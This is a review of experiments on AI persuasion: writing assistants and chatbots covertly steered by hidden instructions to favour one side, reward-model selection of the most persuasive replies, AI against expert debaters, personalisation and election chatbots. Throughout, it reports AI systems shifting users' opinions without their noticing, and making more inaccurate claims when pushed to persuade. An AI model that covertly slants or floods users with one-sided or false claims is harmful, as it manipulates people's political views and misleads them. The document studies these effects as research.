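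For half of these participants, a hidden instruction told GPT-3 to explain why social media is good for society, and for the other half, why it is bad. One instruction at the start was not enough, because GPT-3 agreed with people who argued firmly for the opposite view, so the researchers inserted another just before the last sentence each person had written. In the final version, 86 per cent of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the intended answer.

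Another 500 people judged the posts sentence by sentence. In the control group, 28 per cent of sentences argued that social media is good and 38 per cent that it is bad. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and people with the critical assistant were 2.0 times as likely to argue that it is bad. These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably odds ratios. If so, the favourable assistant raised the share of positive sentences from 28 to about 44 per cent, rather than doubling it to about 57 per cent.

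Haste explained part of this effect. Participants who finished in under 160 seconds differed more from the control group than those who took four to six minutes (0.38 versus 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1). But the slower writers' posts still leaned toward the assistant's side, and most participants did not just accept suggestions until their post was finished. On average, participants wrote 63 per cent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and about a quarter accepted no suggestions.

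In a survey after the writing task, 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35 per cent of the control group, an effect of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved opinions by 0.19 SD in the other direction. Both effects are less than half the effect on the posts (about 0.5 SD) and close to what Xu and colleagues found for one-sided search summaries. Because the two assistants moved people in opposite directions, the effect can't be due simply to having help with writing.

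The researchers asked participants about their pre-task opinions only at the end, because stating a view beforehand might have committed people to it. These recollections also leaned toward the assistant's side, by 0.14 SD, although random assignment should have made the groups' earlier views about equal. Some people seem to have mistaken an opinion they had just picked up for one they already held.

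Few participants said they had noticed a slant. Among people whose recalled opinion matched the assistant's, 10 per cent disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among those with the opposite opinion, 30 per cent disagreed and more than half agreed. The question combined balance with reasonableness, so a person who found the suggestions lopsided but sensible may not have known how to answer. Only about 20 per cent of people who disagreed with the assistant and 34 per cent of those who agreed with it thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

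When the researchers asked what the study was about, only about 14 per cent of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions, so demand effects are less likely.

### More issues, and warnings that failed

The 2023 experiment covered only one topic, on which many people have mixed feelings. Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers extended it in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of these two experiments.

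In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing. One group had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, and a control group had none. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without suggestions. Afterwards everyone rated several issues, most of which were unrelated to testing so that participants wouldn't guess the purpose of the study.

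People with the slanted assistant ended up almost half a point closer to its position than the control group on a five-point scale, equivalent to about 12 points on a 0-to-100 scale. The five-point scale ran from "no" to "yes" with "not sure" in the middle, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. A move from 2 to 3 could therefore reflect a change of opinion or a loss of certainty.

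The second experiment fills the main gap in the 2023 design by asking 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task, so nobody had to recall them later. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Opinions moved toward the assistant's side, while the control group's did not move. Some of these topics are much more divisive than social media, so the effect does not depend on people having weak views. It may well be smaller when views are strong.

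About three-quarters of the people who got slanted suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warning participants about the slant before the task, or debriefing them straight after it, did not reduce the shift in their opinions, though the researchers had expected it to. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

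The wording of the warnings may again explain why this seems inconsistent with DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that partisan warnings made a chatbot about a quarter less persuasive. Science News compares the writing-assistant warning to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which gives people little reason to think that anyone is working against them. People absorbed in writing may also forget a warning they read several minutes earlier. Williams-Ceci suspects that warnings only work if they appear next to the suggestions.

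The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. Its 1,097 participants were divided among at least four groups, which left too few people in each to rule out a reduction of 2 or 3 points out of 100, the size Orchinik and Rand found for their warnings. The failed debriefing is more discouraging, because it suggests that people who form an opinion with a slanted tool may keep it after learning about the slant.

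### Chatbots that lean left or right

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied people who ask a chatbot for information or advice. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats through Prolific and gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. They created the slant by adding hidden text to each message. Participants knew they would be using AI language models but not that some of the models were biased. They had to send at least three messages in each of two tasks, and sent five on average.

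In one task, people gave their opinions on two obscure subjects before and after discussing them with the chatbot. One was a subject conservatives tend to favour, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage, and the other was one liberals tend to favour, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a wildlife law. Four in five participants began by asking what the subject was.

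The slanted chatbots changed opinions in five of eight comparisons with the neutral one. Democrats who discussed a conservative subject with the conservative chatbot had about 2.7 times the odds of a larger shift in favour of that subject. Republicans who discussed a conservative subject with the liberal chatbot had about 2.2 times the odds of a larger shift against it. The conservative chatbot's effects were strongest on liberal subjects, where the odds ratio was about 4 for both parties. The liberal chatbot had no detectable effect on those subjects.

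That asymmetry arises partly because the slanted chatbots were compared with a neutral one. On liberal subjects, the neutral chatbot also moved members of both parties in a liberal direction. The liberal chatbot therefore had little additional effect, and the conservative chatbot's effect looked larger than it would have in comparison with a group that had no conversation.

The other task was closer to a decision. Participants played a mayor who divides money among four services, submitted their plan to the chatbot for feedback, discussed it, and then made a final plan. The changes among people whose chatbot leaned toward the other party, in percentage points of the budget, were as follows:

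| | Democrats with conservative chatbot | Republicans with liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

All eight changes over time went in the direction of the chatbot's slant, but only four differed significantly, at the 5 per cent level, from the changes with the neutral chatbot. These were education and veterans for Democrats, and education and public safety for Republicans. Nearly half of participants asked the chatbot what it thought of the budget, so many were treating it as an adviser.

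The slanted chatbots influenced users mainly through framing. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the conversations and found that the conservative chatbot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. The three versions did not differ significantly in their use of persuasion techniques such as repetition or appeals to authority.

The shifts across party lines are less surprising given the topics. Few Democrats have a settled view of the Lacey Act or know what their party thinks of it, and there is no party line on a mayor's budget. People may resist more when a chatbot contradicts values they care about. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), liberal participants often cited social welfare or opposition to war when resisting a chatbot that argued for higher spending, and some users whose values clashed with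 the chatbot's moved the other way.

Both tasks also made people discuss politics with the chatbot. The subject may rarely come up in everyday use, which is probably why a covertly slanted chatbot moved opinions by only 0.034 SD in the field experiment *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026).

### Does knowing about AI help?

Fisher and colleagues conclude that people who knew more about AI were less susceptible, and recommend AI education. The evidence is weak, partly because participants only said whether they knew more or less about AI than the general population. The result was also significant at the 5 per cent level only for Democrats discussing conservative subjects, though two of the budget results came close.

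The regression may not test whether knowing about AI protects people from a chatbot's slant. The researchers describe adding AI knowledge as a control variable, so its coefficient would show that Democrats who knew about AI moved less toward conservative positions whichever chatbot they used, including the neutral one. To test for protection, they would need to compare the slant's effect on people with more and less knowledge of AI.

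Noticing the slant made no detectable difference. Of the people with a slanted chatbot, 54 per cent recognized it as biased, and their views shifted about as much as those of the people who didn't. There were only about 100 of them, and people who disagreed with the chatbot from the start were probably more likely to call it biased, so this is weak evidence too. Still, it is consistent with the writing experiments, where warnings also failed.

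### Why writing with a slanted assistant changes opinions

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions contain arguments people had not thought of. The group that read a list of arguments changed their opinions less than the group that had the slanted assistant, so reading the arguments once does not account for the whole effect. The difference may simply be that the suggestions got more attention, because they kept appearing next to the cursor as people wrote, while the list came before the essay.

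People may also adopt a view because they have written it. Suppose a woman has no firm opinion on the city's traffic charge, and with an assistant's help she writes three sentences about its harm to night-shift workers. According to self-perception theory, she may infer from her own text that she opposes the charge. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts that she will adjust her stated opinion because a mismatch with what she wrote would be uncomfortable. Or she may just think of the shift workers when someone asks her opinion a few minutes later, which psychologists call biased scanning. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team did not design its experiments to choose between these theories.

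An AI assistant can shift people's opinions even if they accept none of its suggestions. About 30 per cent of participants in the standardized testing experiment accepted none, and their opinions still shifted. These participants chose not to accept the suggestions, so they may have differed from the control group from the start. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true in the standardized testing experiment, the participants who accepted none started out further from the AI's position than average, and comparing them with the control group probably understates the effect on them.

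Suggestions can influence a text without appearing in it, by replacing arguments the writer would have thought of herself. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reactive Writers* by interviewing 19 people while they watched a replay of their own writing session. They also analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

Several participants described losing their train of thought. "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading," said one. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". A third disliked the assistant's positive tone and argued against it, but still wrote about the subjects it had raised. Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, although they couldn't control which ideas the assistant offered.

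The logs fit this account. Suggestions were on the screen for about 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. Without an assistant, the same pauses would have been at least 37 seconds shorter. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about four times the odds of covering it in their post, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

Those ratios overstate the assistant's influence because it continued whatever people had just typed, so someone who began a sentence about addiction would get suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and shows that the assistants did change which subjects people covered. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than the control group did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about staying in touch with friends and the wider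 world. It is less clear whether this also changed their opinions, and Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is not strictly causal.

Writing can't be the only way opinions change, since the people in the experiment by Fisher and colleagues mostly asked questions and their opinions still shifted. One useful test for writing assistants would be to have half the participants list their own arguments before seeing any suggestions. If the assistant changes opinions by crowding out people's own ideas, listing those ideas first should weaken the effect considerably. Naaman told Science News that he already turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

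### How AI help changes the way writers come across

*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) studied assistants that, unlike the tools described so far, were not set up to take a side. In the main experiment, 1,501 British adults each gave their views on three political proposals by rating their agreement, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph from the rating, the list or the person's own paragraph, and the researchers asked each participant to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion.

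Writers edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time, usually very little, and preferred it to their own in 63 per cent of cases. More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written. Compared with the writers' own unaided paragraphs, the AI versions made the writers seem more extreme in their opinions, by 4.5 points out of 100, and more confident, by 7.8 points. They also made the writers seem much better informed and more likely to be well educated.

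Writers whose own paragraph made them seem unsure gained about 18 points in perceived confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. A reader who sees many such texts could easily conclude that hardly anyone has doubts about the subject.

Most writers said they would not want AI to make them seem more extreme. Yet in a follow-up with 669 writers, a notice that AI tends to do this did not lead them to edit more or to choose their own paragraph more often. Instructing the models to preserve the writer's position did not clearly help either. It worked better to generate several versions and automatically pick the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity by about half, but people liked the results less, partly because they also seemed less confident and less clear.

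The final experiment tested whether such text is also more persuasive. For each of five proposals, 7,996 readers rated their agreement before and after reading a paragraph. The paragraph was either a human or AI-assisted opinion from the main experiment, or an off-topic control text that took no political position. On a scale from 0 to 100, AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further toward the writer's position than human ones did. The difference was 2.87 points when the AI version had greatly changed how the writer came across, and close to zero when it had changed this little.

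Röttger and colleagues infer that the distortion itself makes the text more persuasive, but differences in writing quality could explain their data more simply. The AI changed impressions most when the person's own paragraph was weak, so the high-distortion comparisons were probably between AI text and worse human writing. The measure of distortion also combined 20 ratings, including clarity and informativeness, and a clearer, more informative paragraph might persuade people without seeming any more extreme.

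The quality of the human writing may also explain why Bai and colleagues found no difference between AI and human messages. Their human writers were competing for a prize for the most persuasive message, while these writers were only explaining what they thought. AI help probably makes an ordinary paragraph slightly more convincing. It is unknown how much of a deliberate slant would pass to readers in this way, because the judges in the 2023 experiment labelled the posts about social media but did not say whether the posts had changed their own minds.

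## Chatbots instructed to argue for a position

A chatbot can present a whole argument and answer the user's objections, whereas a writing assistant offers a few words at a time. In the largest experiments on AI persuasion, researchers told chatbots to persuade people and varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what made it more persuasive. They have since tested chatbots against skilled human persuaders.

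### How a dialogue trial runs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with the same procedure. Each participant received one political issue at random, rated their agreement with several statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. Software then randomly assigned them to a persuasive conversation with a chatbot or to a control group that had none. The chatbot argued for a fixed position, whatever the participant already thought. After two to ten turns (a turn is one message from each side), the participant rated the same statements again and learned what the study was about.

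The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' final ratings, adjusted for their initial ratings. In some trials, the control group chats with an AI about an unrelated subject, so simply talking to a chatbot can't account for the difference.

Participants could leave with their full fee after two turns, but on average they stayed for seven turns and nine minutes, so many seem to have found the conversation interesting.

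### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

The three experiments ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults recruited through Prolific. On average, the chatbots moved opinions by 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position.

Some participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead of talking to it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message, by 41 per cent (about 3 points) for GPT-4o and 52 per cent (about 3.6 points) for GPT-4.5. These figures imply that the messages alone moved people by about 7 points, well above the 2 to 4 points that Bai and colleagues found for AI messages in 2022. The models were newer and the issues were different, and the data don't show which mattered more.

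Hackenburg and colleagues then estimated how much each change to the chatbot added:

| Change | Extra persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Sending the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most: open models | 2.32 |
| The same method: commercial models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |
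| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Information about the user | 0.43 |

The figure for computing power measures the effect of model size. It is most reliable for open models, which anyone can download and modify, because the researchers gave them all the same conversational training, so only their scale differed. Among commercial models, the larger ones were not reliably more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were thought to be equal in size. This gap is larger than the gain the researchers' curve predicts from a hundredfold increase in computing power. It probably comes from post-training, in which a company adjusts how a finished model responds, but OpenAI's methods are not public.

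The most effective post-training method in the experiments used a reward model, a second program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the person's opinion most. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore achieve this effect without one of the largest models or the permission of the company that runs it.

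The researchers also gave each chatbot one of eight instructions at random. The basic instruction, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, produced an effect of 8.34 points. Telling the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence raised the effect to 10.60 points. Two techniques from political psychology were less persuasive than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's views at length before arguing.

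### More claims and less accuracy

To see why the information instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues measured information density, the number of checkable factual claims in each conversation. They used GPT-4o to count the claims, and its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information instruction and fewer than 10 with the other instructions.

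Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in effects across all versions of the chatbot, and 75 per cent among commercial models. This is strong but indirect evidence that making more claims makes a chatbot more persuasive, because the researchers randomly assigned the instructions, not the number of claims, and an instruction to give evidence probably changes a chatbot's tone and structure too.

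A version of GPT-4o with web search checked 466,769 of the claims and rated 81 per cent as more accurate than not. But accuracy fell in many of the settings that made chatbots more persuasive. The information instruction cut the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent for the newer GPT-4o. It cut GPT-4.5's share from 70 to 56 per cent in one experiment and from 82 to 72 per cent in another. The newer GPT-4o was also more persuasive than the older one but about 12.5 percentage points less accurate.

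David Rand, a senior author of the paper, argues in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that must supply many facts eventually runs out of good ones. The data fit this explanation, because inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than accurate ones once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims, and telling the model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

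More persuasive models are not always less accurate. Among open models with the same training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Training on successful conversations made models about 5 percentage points more accurate without making them less persuasive. Models seem to become less accurate when someone pushes them to make more claims than they can support.

In the 500 conversations whose settings the researchers expected to be most persuasive, the chatbots moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who had disagreed. They made an average of 22.1 claims per conversation, of which 29.7 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent across all conversations. That is about six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one overall.

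These accuracy scores also don't account for what the chatbots left out. Rand says in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) that even arguments based on accurate claims "can still mislead by omission".

### The contest with human experts

In the GPT-4o system card, a safety report published in August 2024, OpenAI said that the model's political articles and chatbots were no more persuasive overall than articles by professional writers. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that chatbots were more persuasive than every group of human persuaders the researchers could recruit.

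Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals with a person or an AI, and the researchers did not tell them which. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral subject. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all given the information instruction that had worked best in the earlier trials.

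| Human persuaders | Number | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the best tenth of 1,154 people in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy positions that everyone in the contest would argue for and did an average of eight hours of paid research. They competed for a top prize of £1,000 and a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

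The researchers then showed 43 of the debaters how they had lost. A coaching tool let them talk to the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they argued the same issues again. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

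The last two rows of the table may understate how much coaching helped, because they measure the AI's lead differently. The 4.6-point lead before coaching pools the AI's results from three experiments, while the 4.1-point lead after coaching compares the debaters only with the AI conversations in their own experiment. Measured the second way, the lead fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters improved by less than that, which suggests that the AI also did slightly worse the second time.

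Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders. When the researchers estimated each human's effect separately, the highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 4 points below the AI's average.

People may well report a larger change of mind to please the researchers, but such demand effects probably explain little of the AI's lead, because those who had talked to a human persuader had the same reason to do so. The setting did favour the AI, since human persuaders could not paste in prepared text and had to wait for the other person's reply before typing. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and friends or trusted doctors might do better.

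The fourth experiment tested behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for years. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The result may not extend to large gifts or votes, because the sums were small and the AI in this experiment was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

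### Is it the quantity of information?

The elite debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. To test whether length and speed affected persuasiveness, the researchers limited some of the chatbots to messages of about 51 words and delayed each message by about 92 seconds. These chatbots were 4.2 points less persuasive than the unrestricted ones and, on average, no more or less persuasive than the coached debaters (95 per cent interval for the difference: −1.7 to 1.6).

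The restriction also cut the number of factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 counts as much as going from 20 to 40. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well, accounting for 75 per cent of the differences.

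Participants' own ratings are consistent with this. When the AI had to be slow and brief, people gave ratings about 12 points lower (out of 100) for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Their ratings for enjoying the conversation and feeling understood by their partner were only 6 to 7 points lower.

Several other explanations for the AI's advantage fit the evidence poorly. People talked with the restricted AI for almost as many turns as with the unrestricted one, so the AI did not win by keeping them talking. It also did not win by sounding more certain. Schoenegger and colleagues, who compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid humans in a quiz, found that persuaders who used more words such as "completely" were more successful, but in this contest the AI used fewer such words than the humans did. The humans do not seem to have lost by relying on dry facts either. In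 71 per cent of human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or listening, and these conversations were no more persuasive than the others.

Length is harder to separate from information, since messages with more claims usually have more words. When the researchers included both in one model, the number of claims was more closely related to persuasion than the number of words. But they restricted length and speed at the same time, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. People can think of objections during the minute and a half they wait for a slow reply, and they have a lot to answer when a long reply arrives all at once.

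The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters made far fewer claims than the restricted AI and were just as persuasive. Coaching added about 1.6 claims per conversation, an increase of 54 per cent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made about 12. Debaters may choose or explain their points better. In the researchers' model, humans are 1.4 points more persuasive than an AI that makes the same number of claims, though this difference just misses statistical significance. The AI seems to have won because it could make eight times as many claims, even if each one may have been less persuasive.

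It is also unclear why including more claims makes text more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. This last possibility is the most troubling because people would be responding to the amount of evidence rather than the reasons themselves, which is closer to manipulation in the sense El-Sayed and colleagues use.

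Some evidence suggests that participants did not weigh the claims very carefully. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as closely associated as accurate ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot. Self-rated knowledge can apparently rise with the amount of one-sided text, whether or not it is true, although the experiment had no two-sided conversation for comparison.

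A much smaller experiment is compatible with the same account. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (Havin and Kleinman, 2025), Israelis discussed five policy questions in Hebrew on Telegram, with either another person or a GPT-4 bot. A second model shortened the bot's messages and matched them to the user's style. People changed 19.2 per cent of their yes-or-no answers after talking to the bot and 23.6 per cent after talking to a person. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a large effect.

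Havin and Kleinman also measured attitude certainty, which rose significantly after conversations with either kind of partner, and by about as much among people who kept their opinion as among those who changed it. The experiment had no comparison group that skipped the discussion or the reading, so some of the rise may have come from answering the same questions twice.

### Models from four companies

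*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) is the main challenge to the idea that more information always makes chatbots more persuasive. The study tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on 19,145 participants. The issues were a $15 minimum wage in the United States and in-state college tuition rates for illegal immigrants there. Half of the chatbots received a plain instruction to persuade, and the others received the information-focused instruction that had worked best in Britain.

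In their second experiment, in November 2025, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. The effects below are percentage-point differences from a control group in the share of participants who switched to the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with shifts on a 0-to-100 agreement scale.

| Model | Both instructions | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
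| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Claude was the most persuasive model overall and Grok the least. An earlier experiment in August 2025, with older models from three of the companies, gave much the same order. But the order depends on the instructions, since GPT-5 with the plain instruction was slightly more persuasive than Claude with either instruction. The estimates for individual models are also imprecise, and only the gap between Claude and Grok is reasonably clear.

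On average, the information instruction was no better than the plain one. It nearly halved GPT-5's effect and, in the earlier experiment, reduced GPT-4.1's from 17.1 to 12.7 points. It increased the effects of Claude and Grok, but these gains were small compared with their margins of error, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the losses in OpenAI's models.

Chen and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the conversations for their use of ten persuasive strategies. Conversations that relied more on sources, evidence and numbers did not change opinions more. Opinions changed most in conversations where the chatbot suggested an action, such as calling a state representative, and GPT-5 did this especially often when given the plain instruction. However, the change in opinion may have led to the suggestion, because a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a representative once the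 user has started to agree.

These results show that telling a model to use more facts does not reliably make it more persuasive, since the instruction worked for GPT-4o but failed for its successors. They don't refute the account based on quantity, because the ratings measured how prominent evidence was, on a five-point scale, rather than how many claims the chatbot made. The median chatbot wrote 757 words to the participant's 68, so even the plain instruction may have produced plenty of information, and asking for more may have made GPT-5 tedious.

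The August experiment also included a real campaign advertisement in favour of the tuition policy, which raised support by 13.5 percentage points, compared with 20.3 for the chatbots. The comparison is useful because everyone came from the same pool of participants, but the advertisement lasted 30 to 60 seconds, while the typical chatbot conversation had seven turns. A campaign would have to consider how many people would watch the whole advertisement or finish the conversation.

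### Whether personalisation matters

Many people have feared that AI would persuade by tailoring its arguments to what it knows about each person. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 Americans debated either GPT-4 or another person on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation.

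Debating GPT-4 when it had this information raised people's odds of ending closer to their opponent's view by 81.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 26.0 to 160.7), compared with debating a human who lacked it. Without the information, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9 per cent, which was not statistically significant. Human opponents were not detectably more persuasive when they had the same information.

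The paper originally reported a significant difference between GPT-4 with and without personalisation, but the researchers published a correction in September 2026. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the personalised version has 48.7 per cent higher odds than the ordinary one, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent. The experiment therefore leaves open whether personalisation adds a great deal or nothing.

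Earlier studies of written messages also had mixed results. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a working paper on the same debates, cites one experiment in which tailoring political messages made no significant difference, one in which it helped slightly, and one in which it clearly helped. The third, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched messages to personality traits and moral values, and covered consumer products and health as well as politics.

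In their British trials, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured the effect of personalisation much more precisely. They tested three methods, ranging from adding the participant's own explanation of their view to the chatbot's instructions, to training a reward model on nine further personal details. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method added more than 1 point. Personalisation therefore has a real effect, but on political issues it makes a chatbot only about a twentieth more persuasive than it is without it.

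The two sets of results may be compatible, because the debates gave the chatbot less room to argue than the British conversations did. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages. A debater with so little space has to choose which argument to make, and knowing the listener's age and politics could help. A chatbot that makes 25 claims can include one that appeals to nearly any user, and in an open conversation it can adapt to what the user writes even without a profile. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying personalisation and message length in the same experiment.

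Participants in the debates also had to argue for an assigned side. In every condition except personalised GPT-4, they tended to move toward the side they had just defended, much as writing with a slanted assistant changes writers' opinions. Part of GPT-4's effect may have been to cancel this shift.

### Conversations with voters in three countries

Opinions about candidates may be harder to change than opinions about policies, because many voters have already taken sides. Hause Lin, Rand and colleagues tested this before three national elections and published the results in *Nature* in December 2025. Participants rated the candidates, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported one of them, and rated the candidates again. They knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be respectful and to use facts,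 according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025).

Waldron gives the effects on people who started out on the other side, and Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* gives the size of an additional experiment on a ballot measure in Massachusetts:

| Vote | Participants | Shift toward the chatbot's side among opponents (points out of 100) |
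|---|---|---|
| United States, president, 2024 | more than 2,300 | 3.9 (Trump voters), 1.5 (Harris voters) |
| Canada, federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 |
| Poland, president, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 |
| Massachusetts, legalizing psychedelics, 2024 | about 500 | more than 10 (all participants) |

Accounts of the American figures differ. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs?* reports a shift of more than 2 points among Harris voters, while Science News reverses the figures for the two groups. All the accounts report an effect below 4 points, less than half the effect in Canada or Poland.

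The most likely reason is that by the late summer of 2024 most Americans already knew a lot about Donald Trump, while few people in Massachusetts had a settled view on psychedelics. Biased search rankings likewise had smaller effects on Indian voters who already knew the candidates. Even so, the shift among Trump voters was about four times the effect of television advertisements in earlier American elections, though this comparison is rough because the samples differed.

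People who come to feel warmer toward a candidate do not usually change their vote. According to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, roughly one person in ten in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States reported a change in voting intention. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who was not involved in the studies, told Science News that the chatbot changed how people felt about the opposing candidate but not about their own.

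Facts mattered here too. Chatbots that talked about policies were more persuasive than those that talked about personality, and a version forbidden to use facts was much less persuasive. Chen and colleagues object that forbidding a model to use facts may make its writing worse in other ways, so this test probably overstates how much the facts themselves contributed.

The chatbots' claims were mostly accurate, but in all three countries those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. Politically balanced groups of ordinary people reached the same conclusion as the AI fact-checker. Gordon Pennycook, another of the researchers, compares this difference with the finding that right-leaning social media users share more inaccurate information. The models may have learned the pattern from such text, although the experiment does not show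 where it came from.

### How long the effects last

The effects of a single conversation outlast the survey but fade considerably. In the British trials, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Vargiu and Nai report that about a third remained in the American election experiment, which would leave a shift of little more than 1 point for a Trump voter.

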